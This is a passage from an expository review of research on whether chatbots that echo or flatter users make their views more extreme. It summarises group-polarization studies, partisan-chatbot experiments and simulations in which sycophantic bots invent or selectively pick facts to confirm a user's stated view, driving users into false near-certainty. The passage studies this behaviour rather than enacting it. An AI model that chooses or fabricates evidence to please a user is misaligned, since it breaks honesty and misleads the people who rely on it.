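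Students became 0.09 points more extreme each time they stated a view, so six statements added about half a point. Hearing someone else's view added 0.05 points each time, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The number of different people they heard from seemed to matter more, at 0.21 points per person, although this result just missed statistical significance. Hearing three people agree may therefore push someone further toward an extreme than hearing one person agree three times.

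The researchers then looked for what distinguished the groups in which speaking had the strongest effect. They transcribed eight groups with very strong effects and eight with very weak ones, and counted how often one person reused an argument that another had already made. The correlation between this count and the effect of speaking was 0.62. It was 0.57 for the cases in which a listener had picked up the speaker's own argument and given it back. How often people simply stated their position made no difference. (Comparing only the groups at the extremes tends to inflate correlations, so the figure for all 35 groups would probably be lower.)

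To test this properly, the researchers ran a second experiment with 46 groups of three. Two members of each group had to bring up certain issues often during a sixteen-minute discussion. The researchers secretly told the third either to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "I agree with Andy that we should", or to avoid doing so and not even say "Good point!" A third member who was told to reuse arguments acted much like an echoing chatbot, but was a fellow student with opinions of their own.

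In the reusing groups, each extra statement of a view added 0.44 points of extremity. In the other groups it added 0.14, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is the closest that research on human groups comes to an experiment on echoing, but the evidence is less firm than the threefold difference suggests. The difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and it passed the usual threshold of 0.05 only when the researchers left out one group. They had a reason to do so, since its members had almost nothing to say and declared at least thirty times that they knew nothing about the issue. But a result that depends on one group out of 44 is fragile. (They had already excluded two groups whose members disagreed too much.)

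A more important limitation is that average extremity, which rose from 8.36 to 8.85 over the discussion, did not rise reliably more in the groups with a reuser. In those groups, the change in a person's views on an issue depended more strongly on how much that person had talked about it. The experiment therefore suggests that echoing makes speaking more polarizing, but it doesn't show that echoing makes a group more extreme overall. Part of the reason may be that the instructions worked only partially. In the ten groups the researchers checked, members reused an argument eleven times on average when one of them was supposed to, and six times when nobody was.

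Brauer and colleagues offer three reasons why hearing one's own argument from someone else might have an effect. It could make the argument easier to remember, or make the person who made it feel responsible for it. They favour a third explanation, that people take the repetition as a sign that the argument was good. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

It's also possible that repetition doesn't change attitudes at all. *Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011) considers whether people misread ambiguous rating scales and report how confident they are instead. Someone who has defended the closure six times may feel surer of her view and move her rating from 70 to 80, even though she wants the same thing as before. The rise in extremity would then be a measurement error.

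### When like-minded discussion is a danger, and when it isn't

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used group polarization to question the value of political deliberation. Philosophers from Aristotle to John Rawls had praised deliberation because people with different knowledge can correct each other. Sunstein replied that if discussion merely pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, there is no systematic reason to expect better decisions from it. The shift depends on who happens to be in the group, and it would occur whether the group started out right or wrong. He warned that people "hearing echoes of their own voices" could become extreme without justification, and proposed that commissions, courts and legislative committees include a range of reasonable views. He admitted, though, that nobody can say which views a group needs without already having some opinion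 on the question.

Sunstein applied the idea widely, to juries, feuds, ethnic conflict and the internet. In *Going to Extremes* (2009), he stated it without much qualification, writing that "Groups go to extremes", although he added that members "usually" end up at a more extreme position. He and David Schkade also found evidence outside the laboratory, in American federal appeals courts. Republican-appointed judges voted far more conservatively when they sat with two other Republican appointees than when the panel included at least one Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees, similarly, voted more liberally when they sat with two other Democratic appointees.

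Calling this a law was too strong, however. The main counterexample is the deliberative polls run by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a varied sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material and then discusses an issue in small moderated groups. Sunstein (2000) acknowledges in his footnotes that these groups do not polarize, at least not systematically. He attributes the difference to the setting, because participants in the polarizing experiments supply all the arguments themselves.

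The pooling example shows why that could make such a difference. If Ana, Ben and Carla had first read a fair briefing with all six arguments on each side, they would have moved from +1 to 0 and had no new arguments to share. But deliberative polls also mix people who disagree, so we can't tell from their success whether the briefing, the mixture or the moderators prevented polarization.

*Group polarization*, an article on a wiki about deliberation, cites work by Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues and by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues that found no polarization in like-minded groups that deliberated. So like-mindedness doesn't always make a group more extreme, and how the group conducts its discussion probably matters too.

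People in organised deliberations do still change their minds. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom, and how good each argument was, at a nationally representative event. Well-justified arguments made directly to another participant consistently predicted changes of opinion. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* (2019) used a large randomised experiment to measure the same kind of influence, separating real changes in people's preferences from random error in their answers. Both studies fit the idea that arguments cause much of the opinion change in discussion. People in like-minded groups, unlike those in mixed groups, hear arguments mostly for one side.

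How much this matters for society depends on how often people talk only with those who agree with them. This seems to be less common online than the idea of the echo chamber suggests. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2011 that the audiences of American news websites were less segregated by ideology than people's face-to-face contacts, among whom family and trusted friends were the most segregated. Their data came from before social media became a main source of news, but a 2018 survey of British internet users by Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank also found that people who were interested in politics or used varied media tended to avoid echo chambers.

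## Which of these causes are present when a chatbot restates a view

An echoing chatbot and a like-minded friend both tell the user she's right. But members of a like-minded group also exchange arguments, show each other where they stand and feel that they're on the same side. A chatbot may do only some of this, so its effects may differ from a group's.

### New arguments

Ana, from the pooling example, knows two arguments for closing Main Street and one against, so her balance is +1. Suppose she talks to a chatbot instead of Ben and Carla. Her balance afterwards depends on the kind of reply she gets.

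| Reply | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming paraphrase | less noise, safer crossing | deliveries | +1 |
| One-sided support | less noise, safer crossing, cleaner air, easier window-shopping, café tables | deliveries | +4 |
| Balanced answer | less noise, safer crossing | deliveries, traffic in the streets behind, access for people who can't walk far | −1 |

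Ana stays at +1 however often the chatbot repeats its paraphrase. If people in like-minded groups became more extreme only because they heard new arguments, merely restating a user's view would have no effect.

This cause is present again when a chatbot gives one-sided support, perhaps more strongly than in a group. Ben and Carla soon ran out of arguments that Ana hadn't heard, but a chatbot can keep supplying new ones for much longer. Ben or Carla might also have let slip a doubt, which a chatbot that selects its material to suit Ana is less likely to do.

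Many agreeable replies both approve of the user's view and add reasons for it. If such a chatbot makes people more extreme, the added reasons could account for the whole effect. Rathje and colleagues therefore separated validation from facts in an experiment.

### Whether a machine counts as company

The comparison theory applies only when the user has other people to stay ahead of. An echoing chatbot seems to support the closure as strongly as she does, but it's hard to see why she would want to outdo a computer program.

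Hearing a chatbot restate her view might still change how common a user thinks that view is. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in 2007 that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, people judged it to be more common in the group, even when they knew they were hearing from only one person. A user could make the same mistake with a chatbot, especially if she thinks it summarizes what everyone has written. Its agreement would be poor evidence of public opinion, since assistants tend to agree with people on both sides, but she sees only her own conversation.

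Shared identity draws people towards the position that is typical of their group. If Ana rates the closure at 7 out of 10 and takes the chatbot to be a fellow supporter who also says 7, the typical position in this group of two is 7, so shared identity gives her no reason to move. To make her more supportive this way, the chatbot would have to tell her about keener supporters.

People can feel that they're on the same side as a machine, though. In 1996 Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon told some participants that they would be judged as a team with a computer. These participants saw the computer as more similar to themselves and were more open to its suggestions. Party labels may also matter. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with about 3,300 people in Britain and the United States. Counterarguments from a member of the participant's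 own party left political views less polarized than counterarguments from anyone else, but the difference was only marginally significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### A chatbot from one's own party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and its opinion separately. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick the issue that mattered most to their vote and explain their position on it in writing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed each explanation into one sentence beginning "I believe", which the participant could correct. Participants then rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

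Each participant then had a conversation of up to four exchanges with a chatbot, also running GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. It stated both at the start, for example with "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." The researchers also instructed it to present well-reasoned supporting arguments, so the chatbots that agreed gave one-sided support for the participant's view instead of only restating it.

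Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again, along with their feelings towards each party. The table shows the difference in points between each of three groups and the fourth, whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Extremity of own view | How much warmer people felt towards their own party than the other | How far apart people thought the parties were on the issue |
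|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreeing | −1.4 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Other party, agreeing | +1.1 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Other party, disagreeing | −0.7 | −3.0 | −0.9 |

None of the differences in the extremity column is distinguishable from zero. People whose own side agreed with them and gave them more reasons ended up about as extreme as people whose own side disagreed. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the largest of the three differences in extremity was half a point.

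The study was large enough for this to mean something. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from −3.0 to +0.3, so agreement from one's own party could have left people at most about three points more extreme than disagreement did. Extremity here can run from 0 to 50. The difference of one point in 14 that Brauer and colleagues found after like-minded discussion would be about three and a half points on this scale. (The comparison is rough, because they compared discussion with no discussion.)

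There were exceptions to the average results. On topics other than the economy, an own-party chatbot that disagreed left people 2.8 points less extreme than one that agreed, and among Democrats the difference was 2.6 points. On the economy, agreement from the other party left people 3.6 points more extreme than agreement from their own. All three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the analyses were exploratory. The last result is some evidence against the shared identity theory, which predicts that agreement has more effect when it comes from one's own side. People may find agreement from an opponent more surprising, and so take it as better evidence that they are right.

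The experiment might also have missed an effect. Of the participants whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them, 46 percent didn't report that it mostly disagreed, perhaps because it was so polite. Among people who recognised their chatbot's stance, the difference between disagreement and agreement from their own party's chatbot grew to 1.8 points, which still wasn't significant. Participants were also rating a summary of their own opinion, so most probably started near the top of the scale and had little room to become more extreme.

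The study's main limitation is that everyone in it talked to a chatbot. If all four kinds of conversation had made people five points more extreme, the table would look the same. Kim and colleagues can therefore conclude that the chatbot's party and stance made little difference to people's own views, but not that talking to it had no effect.

The same problem affects the results on feelings. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party at 74 out of 100 for warmth and the other party at 27. In a supplementary analysis, this gap grew by about 1.8 points among people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them and shrank by about one point among those whose own-party chatbot disagreed. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from the gap growing after agreement rather than shrinking after disagreement. Without a no-chat control, we can't tell whether it would have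 grown anyway.

The study shows that people can treat a machine as a source of information about other people. When a chatbot speaking for the other party agreed with them, participants placed that party 11 points closer to their own view than the comparison group did. This is the first step in the comparison theory, in which people learn where others stand. Participants didn't measurably take the second step, which is to adjust their own position. Most of these effects had faded a month later, although people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view. An ordinary assistant doesn't claim to speak for a party, so even the first step may be weaker in everyday use.

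### Saying it again

Repeating one's own view is the cause most likely to still apply when the partner is a chatbot, because Downing and colleagues found that it works even without a partner. Someone who types out her case for the closure three times is repeating her view, whether a person or a chatbot reads it.

An echo may get her to make her case again if it ends with a question such as "What makes the crossing feel so unsafe?", but if it only tells her she's right, she may have nothing to add. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people wrote more elaborate messages, with a wider range of words, to chatbots that disagreed with them. Compared with the group whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, the difference was 0.38 standard deviations when the disagreeing chatbot was from their own party and 0.53 when it was from the other. Disagreement may therefore make people state their case more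 fully than agreement does. But defending a view against an objection isn't the same as repeating it to someone who agrees, and the experiment didn't measure how either affects a belief.

Approval may itself help entrench a belief, as a fragile result from Brauer and colleagues' second experiment suggested. A chatbot gives this approval when it restates a user's reasons as good ones.

A chatbot could also make Ana more certain of her view without making it more extreme. In 2007 John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker divided certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. Stating an attitude repeatedly raised clarity, and learning that other people shared it raised correctness. Each made people harder to persuade. A chatbot that gets Ana to restate her view and then agrees with it might raise both, if she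 treats its agreement as she would a person's. She could end the conversation at 70, where she started, but be harder to persuade.

Reading a claim again can also make it seem truer. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared every time, whether they were true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

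An echo repeats the user's view, so it could have this effect without adding evidence. But the students were judging facts that most of them had no opinion about. Ana has believed for months that Main Street is too noisy, and reading it once more can't make it much more familiar. The effect seems more likely to matter for a claim she has only just thought of, such as a guess that the closure would halve accidents. If the chatbot repeats that guess in each of its next five replies, she may start to feel that she knows it.

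### Restating a view without agreeing with it

Research on listening finds that good listening often makes speakers' views less extreme, and good listeners routinely paraphrase what they hear. This is evidence against the assumption, made so far in the case against echoing, that giving people their own views back strengthens those views.

Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*, report four laboratory experiments in which people described their attitudes to better or worse listeners. Those with an empathic, non-judgmental listener became less extreme and more ambivalent, seeing more on both sides of the question. The researchers propose that a good listener makes people less anxious about how they come across, so they feel less need to defend themselves and can admit doubts. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of this research,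 calls this condition psychological safety.

Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to Understand*, tested whether this still works when the listener openly disagrees. In one experiment, 195 people in Israel gave their views on Covid vaccination cards and later discussed them for ten minutes on Zoom with a research assistant. The assistant first said he or she held the opposite view, then listened without arguing. In one group the assistants were attentive, kept eye contact and summarised the speaker's points, with phrases like "I want to make sure I understand". In the other they gave little feedback and seemed distracted at least once.

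Speakers with the attentive listener became 0.37 points less extreme, on a scale where extremity could run from 0 to 4. The others didn't change measurably. The fall is small, but the listener had offered no counterarguments. The speakers also reported that the conversation had made them think more deeply about the topic. (A later project by Moin (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, taught listening skills to people with opposed attitudes and found some evidence of attitude change, though its design can't establish the cause as firmly.)

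Paraphrasing was only one part of good listening in these experiments, so its separate effect is unknown. Eye contact and an attentive face may have produced most of the effect, and a text chatbot has neither. A good listener also relieves the speaker's anxiety, but people talking to a chatbot may be less anxious to begin with because nobody is there to judge them.

In both Brauer and colleagues' experiment and Itzchakov's, a listener gave speakers their own arguments back. Brauer's listeners said they agreed, and speaking seemed to polarize people more, while people became more moderate with Itzchakov's listeners, who had said they disagreed. The studies differ in many other ways, but the difference between endorsing a view and understanding it could explain the opposite results.

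Restating a view differs from agreeing with it in that even an opponent of the view can do it honestly. An opponent of closing Main Street could honestly say to Ana, "You want Main Street closed because it's noisy and you don't feel safe crossing. Have I got that right?" This is a claim about what Ana thinks, and she can correct it. The opponent couldn't honestly say "You're absolutely right, the town should close it", because that is a claim about what the town should do with Main Street.

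However, people don't always distinguish the two. In another of the 2024 experiments, speakers rated an attentive listener's attitude as more similar to their own than a distracted listener's (2.5 against 1.7 on a five-point scale), although both listeners had said they disagreed. The speakers may not have misunderstood, because in the vaccination experiment those who saw more similarity tended to think their own attitude had changed, not that they had persuaded the listener. But a chatbot doesn't usually begin by saying that it disagrees, so its users have less to stop them from taking a careful summary as approval.

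In other listening experiments, speakers with good listeners became clearer about what they thought, but no more certain that they were right once researchers controlled for the overlap between clarity and certainty. Since clarity alone makes people harder to persuade, a listener who understands a view without endorsing it may leave the speaker with a more moderate view but less open to changing it.

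In motivational interviewing, counsellors use restatement to change people's behaviour. William Miller first described the method in 1983 as a way of treating problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Suppose a client says, "I know I should cut down, but a drink is the only thing that relaxes me." The counsellor can restate either half, or both, but counsellors mostly dwell on the client's own reasons for change, so that the client says more about them. The method relies on people being more easily persuaded by their own arguments.

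This suggests that a restatement can influence someone by leaving something out, even if it adds nothing. Ana might write, "I want the street closed, though I do wonder about deliveries." A chatbot that replies, "You're right, it should be closed" does what the counsellor does, but in favour of the view she already held. If it restates both parts, it keeps her doubt in the conversation. The pooling example can't show this difference, because every argument Ana knows counts equally in it, even one she has stopped thinking about.

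### A verdict on each cause

A chatbot that only restates a user's view adds no new arguments, and new arguments are the best-supported explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme. Restatement should therefore have less effect on extremity than discussion in such a group, or than a chatbot that supplies arguments for the user's side. It still provides repetition and approval, which may make people more certain rather than more extreme.

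| Cause | Affirming paraphrase | One-sided support |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Absent | Present |
| Comparison with other people | Untested, and doubtful with a single machine | Chatbots speaking for a party changed beliefs about others, but not measurably people's own views |
| Shared identity | Untested | No overall effect on people's own views when the chatbot claimed to share their party |
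| Repeating one's own view | Present if the reply gets the user to say more | Present if the reply gets the user to say more |
| Approval of one's own arguments | Present, though its effect is uncertain even in human groups | Present only if the reply also endorses the user's reasons |
| Familiarity from repetition | Present, but probably weak for long-held views | Present if the chatbot keeps repeating its new claims |

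## How an echo can mislead a listener who reasons correctly

Repetition, approval and familiarity influence people partly because human judgement is imperfect. But a chatbot can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly, if she is wrong about how it selects its replies. Working out how much a chatbot's agreement should count helps show how this happens.

### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a claim has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

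odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a user is 60 percent sure that Main Street had more accidents last year than the road by the river, and the chatbot replies, "You're right, Main Street is more dangerous." If the chatbot would have said this whatever the police figures were, the reply is equally likely whether she is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so she should stay at 60 percent.

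Few chatbots agree with everything, so suppose instead that this one agrees with 95 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. Its agreement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, and should raise her confidence only from 60 to 64 percent. If it had disagreed, that would have been much stronger evidence, because the ratio would have been 5/20 and her confidence should have dropped to 27 percent.

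An echo misleads a listener if she treats it as an independent adviser's opinion. If she starts out 60 percent confident in a claim and thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, one echo raises her confidence to 82 percent and three raise it to 98. Even if the first reply deserved that much weight, the next two only repeat it, so she should have stayed at 82 percent.

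Economists call this kind of double-counting correlation neglect. To find out how common it is, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an honest but imprecise estimate. One group of participants saw all four numbers, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, and only had to average them to get the best answer, 7.75. The other group saw the 12, but intermediaries had averaged each of the other numbers with it, so these participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew about the averaging and could undo it, since 10.5 is halfway between 12 and 9. Anyone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because the 12 was now part of all of them. (The true number was 10, so double-counting happened to help in this round. It hurt in six of the ten.)

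Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, if it was correct, to 1, if the person had taken every number at face value. The median score was 0.68 in the group with the averaged numbers and 0.05 in the other, with 47 people in each. Tripling the pay made no difference, and people didn't improve over the ten rounds.

In a chat, the user's own opinion corresponds to the 12. The chatbot's replies repeat it, and she may count it again each time. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that the same mistake could also contribute to group polarization. People who have all read the same article may treat one another's opinions as separate evidence.

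Still, the experiment doesn't show that people will be misled by an echo. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0, so the typical participant didn't double-count. A chatbot repeating a user's own sentence is about as simple as such cases get, and many people probably recognize that the repetition isn't new evidence. An echo is harder to recognize when the chatbot adds something that looks like new evidence.

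### A conversation that feeds on itself

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of this harder kind. The simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule and wants to know which of two opposite claims is true. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states a view, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 percent sure of a claim, she asserts it seven times in ten and asserts the opposite the rest of the time.
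2. The bot privately looks up some facts that bear on the question.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whichever reply will most strengthen the view she has just stated, inventing the fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The number π is the bot's sycophancy rate, which runs from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always flattering). When the bot flatters, it supports whatever view the user holds at the time rather than promoting a particular one. Her only mistake is to treat every reply as an honest, random pick.

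Suppose a user wants to know whether closing streets to cars is good for shops, and each fact she hears is a report from another town. If closures are good for shops, three towns in five report higher takings. If they are bad for shops, only two in five do. A report of higher takings therefore has a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and a report of lower takings cancels out one of higher takings. Chandra and colleagues used these probabilities. Their user starts at 50 percent, which is odds of 1, so her belief depends only on how many more reports of higher takings than of lower takings she has heard.

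| Favourable reports minus unfavourable ones | Odds | Belief that closures are good for shops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations take her from complete uncertainty to more than 99 percent confidence. If closures are bad for shops, she has then entered what the researchers call a catastrophic delusional spiral, which means reaching at least 99 percent confidence in the false claim at some point in the conversation. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

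With an impartial bot, fewer than 1 percent of users were unlucky enough to end up deluded. The rate was significantly higher when the bot flattered in one reply out of ten, and it reached 50 percent when the bot always flattered. Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that 44.5 percent of users ended up deluded when the bot flattered in 80 percent of its replies (π = 0.8). The rate levels off near half because a bot that always flatters gives the user no information about the world. She becomes certain of one claim or the other, usually the one she voiced first.

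The rate rises with π because a mistaken user hears more support for her belief. Once she is nearly sure that closures are good for shops, she says so in almost every round. An impartial bot still supports that belief only 40 percent of the time. If half of the bot's replies flatter her, the share rises to 70 percent, because all of the flattering replies support her and so do 40 percent of the honest ones. The evidence she hears now favours the false claim, so updating correctly on it makes her surer of that claim.

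This feedback adds to the damage done by the invented facts. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, and it deluded fewer people than the flattering one at every value of π above 0. With these settings, a bot that only made up random facts would delude about 23 percent of users within 100 rounds, less than half as many as one that always flattered. In real delusional conversations, the user and the chatbot also seem to influence each other, according to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026).

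It is unclear which value of π fits real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put it at 50 to 70 percent, but only as a rough guide. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that, in the same measurements, models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the share of replies in which a chatbot picks or invents evidence to please the user.

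### True facts and forewarned users

Stopping the bot from inventing things reduced spiralling in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, but did not eliminate it. The simulated bot reported only true facts but still chose the one that suited the user best. The rate of spiralling still rose with π and was significantly higher than the impartial bot's even at π = 0.1.

The bot in these simulations had only two facts to choose from in each round. If closures are bad for shops, the chance that at least one of two towns reports higher takings is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent. A flattering bot that had to tell the truth would find no support for the mistaken user in about one round out of three. With five towns, it would find support 92 percent of the time, and with ten, more than 99 percent. A real chatbot can draw on far more than two facts about most subjects, so requiring it to be truthful may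 protect users less than the simulations suggest.

The other remedy is to warn the user. In further simulations, she knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates that rate, π, from its behaviour while working out the answer to her question.

A user who knew that a truthful bot always flattered her could correct for it exactly. Suppose she has just said that closures are good for shops, and the bot can choose between reports from two towns. It will find a favourable report 84 percent of the time if she is right and 64 percent of the time if she is wrong, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. An unfavourable report means that both towns' reports were unfavourable, so she should count it as two.

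Warned users spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often with a bot that flattered in 10 to 50 percent of its replies than with an impartial one. Above that range the rate fell again, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Users who noticed it stopped trusting the bot and their confidence stayed near 50 percent, so they avoided delusion but didn't learn the answer.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, making the bot truthful and warning users, it still misled users significantly more often than an impartial bot did when π was 0.2 or higher. Among warned users, a truthful bot misled more often than one that invented facts, probably because a flattering bot that must tell the truth sometimes has to report something unwelcome and so looks more honest.

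These results are less alarming than they sound. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, points out that the scale on the researchers' charts runs to 60 percent for unwarned users but only to 1.5 percent for warned users. There is also a mathematical limit on the warned user's risk. Her picture of the bot is accurate except that she doesn't know π, and a correct reasoner with an accurate picture who is 99 percent sure should rarely be wrong. Averaged over the values of π she considers possible, she can reach 99 percent confidence in the false claim in at most one conversation out of 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk matters with a billion users. That's true, but it's a much weaker claim than saying that warnings don't work.

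They compare the warned user's position to Bayesian persuasion, an economic result published by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as not. A prosecutor arranges a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, correctly concludes that each incriminated defendant is 50 percent likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60, twice as many as a perfectly accurate test would have led him to convict. Similarly, a user who knows how a chatbot selects its facts may still act differently because of the selection, even though her confidence is justified by what she knows.

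Real people are worse at this than the simulated user. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the case of a truthful flatterer with a forewarned user. A computer drew six numbers, each from 50 to 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only when needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

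In one round, people who had guessed "above" could see 150, 110, 150 and 110, and could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100. The best estimate was 110, but their median answer was 120, halfway between that and 130, the average of the visible numbers. In a comparison group that also saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers, the median answer was 110. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half. Many participants apparently hadn't thought about those numbers, although they knew the rule. Knowing that chatbots flatter may therefore do little for a user who doesn't think about what a particular reply left out.

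### Learning from one's own guess

A chatbot can mislead a user even if it doesn't pick the most flattering fact. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths consider a chatbot that produces examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right. The user thinks the examples come from the world and updates on them by Bayes' rule.

Suppose 100 users are each 60 percent sure that closures are good for shops. Each states a view in proportion to their belief, so about 60 say that closures are good and 40 say that they are bad. The chatbot answers each user with a report from an imagined town where that user's stated view is true. Takings are higher in 3/5 of the reports to the 60 and 2/5 of the reports to the 40, or 52 reports in all. The users who receive these 52 reports become 69.2 percent sure that closures are good, while the other 48 drop to 50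 percent. The average is still 60 percent, whereas real reports would have moved it towards the truth.

| Where the reports come from | Average belief afterwards that closures are good for shops |
|---|---|
| The user's own guess | 60.0% |
| The world, if closures are good for shops | 61.5% |
| The world, if closures are bad for shops | 57.7% |

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief stays the same for any number of hypotheses and rounds, but individual users' beliefs can still change. If the 100 users continue for long enough, about 60 will become certain that closures are good for shops and about 40 that they are bad. The average will still be 60 percent, and none of them will have learned anything about shops. These users would pass the test for entrenchment in *Martingale Score*, because their average belief doesn't change.

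If a bot of the kind that Chandra and colleagues simulated always flattered, all 60 users who said closures were good would hear of higher takings, and the other 40 would hear of lower ones. The average would rise to 61.5 percent whatever the truth was. A group that leaned one way would move further in that direction, much as like-minded people do when they talk to one another.

To test their prediction on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Most soon form a guess that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". In Wason's version they could test other sequences, but they mostly tested ones that fitted their guess. These also fitted Wason's broader rule, which was just that the numbers had to increase, so people took the results as confirmation.

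In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provided the further sequences. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 557 participants to one of five chatbots. Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 three times, once after seeing 2-4-6 and again after each of two sequences from the chatbot.

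| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Validated the participant enthusiastically, with no instructions on which numbers to show | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task with no such instructions (default GPT) | 5.9% |

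Participants with the random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, and their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people whose chatbot contradicted them, but rose by 9.5 points among those whose chatbot confirmed their guess and by 5.4 points among those with the default chatbot. More than nine in ten people with the default chatbot ended with a wrong answer, so most of them had no good reason to become more confident.

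The results on confidence are strong, but those on discovery are mixed. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones. They did, at 8.4 percent against 14.1 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). People using the default chatbot also found the rule less often than those given contradicting sequences, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

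Contradiction may have helped so little because people can respond to it by replacing one narrow guess with another. The researchers' example of a contradicting sequence is 2-8-14, which refutes "going up by two" but still fits "going up in equal steps". Random sequences can rule out several narrow guesses at once. If this explanation is right, people would gain more from evidence chosen without regard to their view than from a chatbot that opposes it.

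The researchers also conclude that the default chatbot behaved just like the one they had told to confirm people's guesses. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their test counted two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, and the default chatbot's rate was only 5.9 percent.

Uneven dropout between the groups can't explain the main result. A final confidence rating was missing for 16.1 percent of people in the random-sequence group but only 1.8 percent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guess. The people who dropped out may have been the most confused, which would make the random sequences look better than they were. But even if 16 percent of that group had left without a final guess and all of them would have been wrong, the discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent.

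The chatbot told to validate people enthusiastically closely matches an affirming paraphrase. Twice as many participants found the rule with it as with the default chatbot, though the researchers don't report a test of this difference. The harm to discovery in this experiment seems to come from the choice of examples rather than from praise. The same goes for the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which every reply contains a fact, real or invented. Both studies are therefore about one-sided support. A pure echo offers no facts to select, so it can mislead a correct reasoner only if she overestimates how much evidence the agreement provides.

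### Changing the assumptions

The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot. Participants in the number puzzle were in the same position, because they couldn't test their own sequences. But most people with a question about their town can also read the local paper or ask a shopkeeper.

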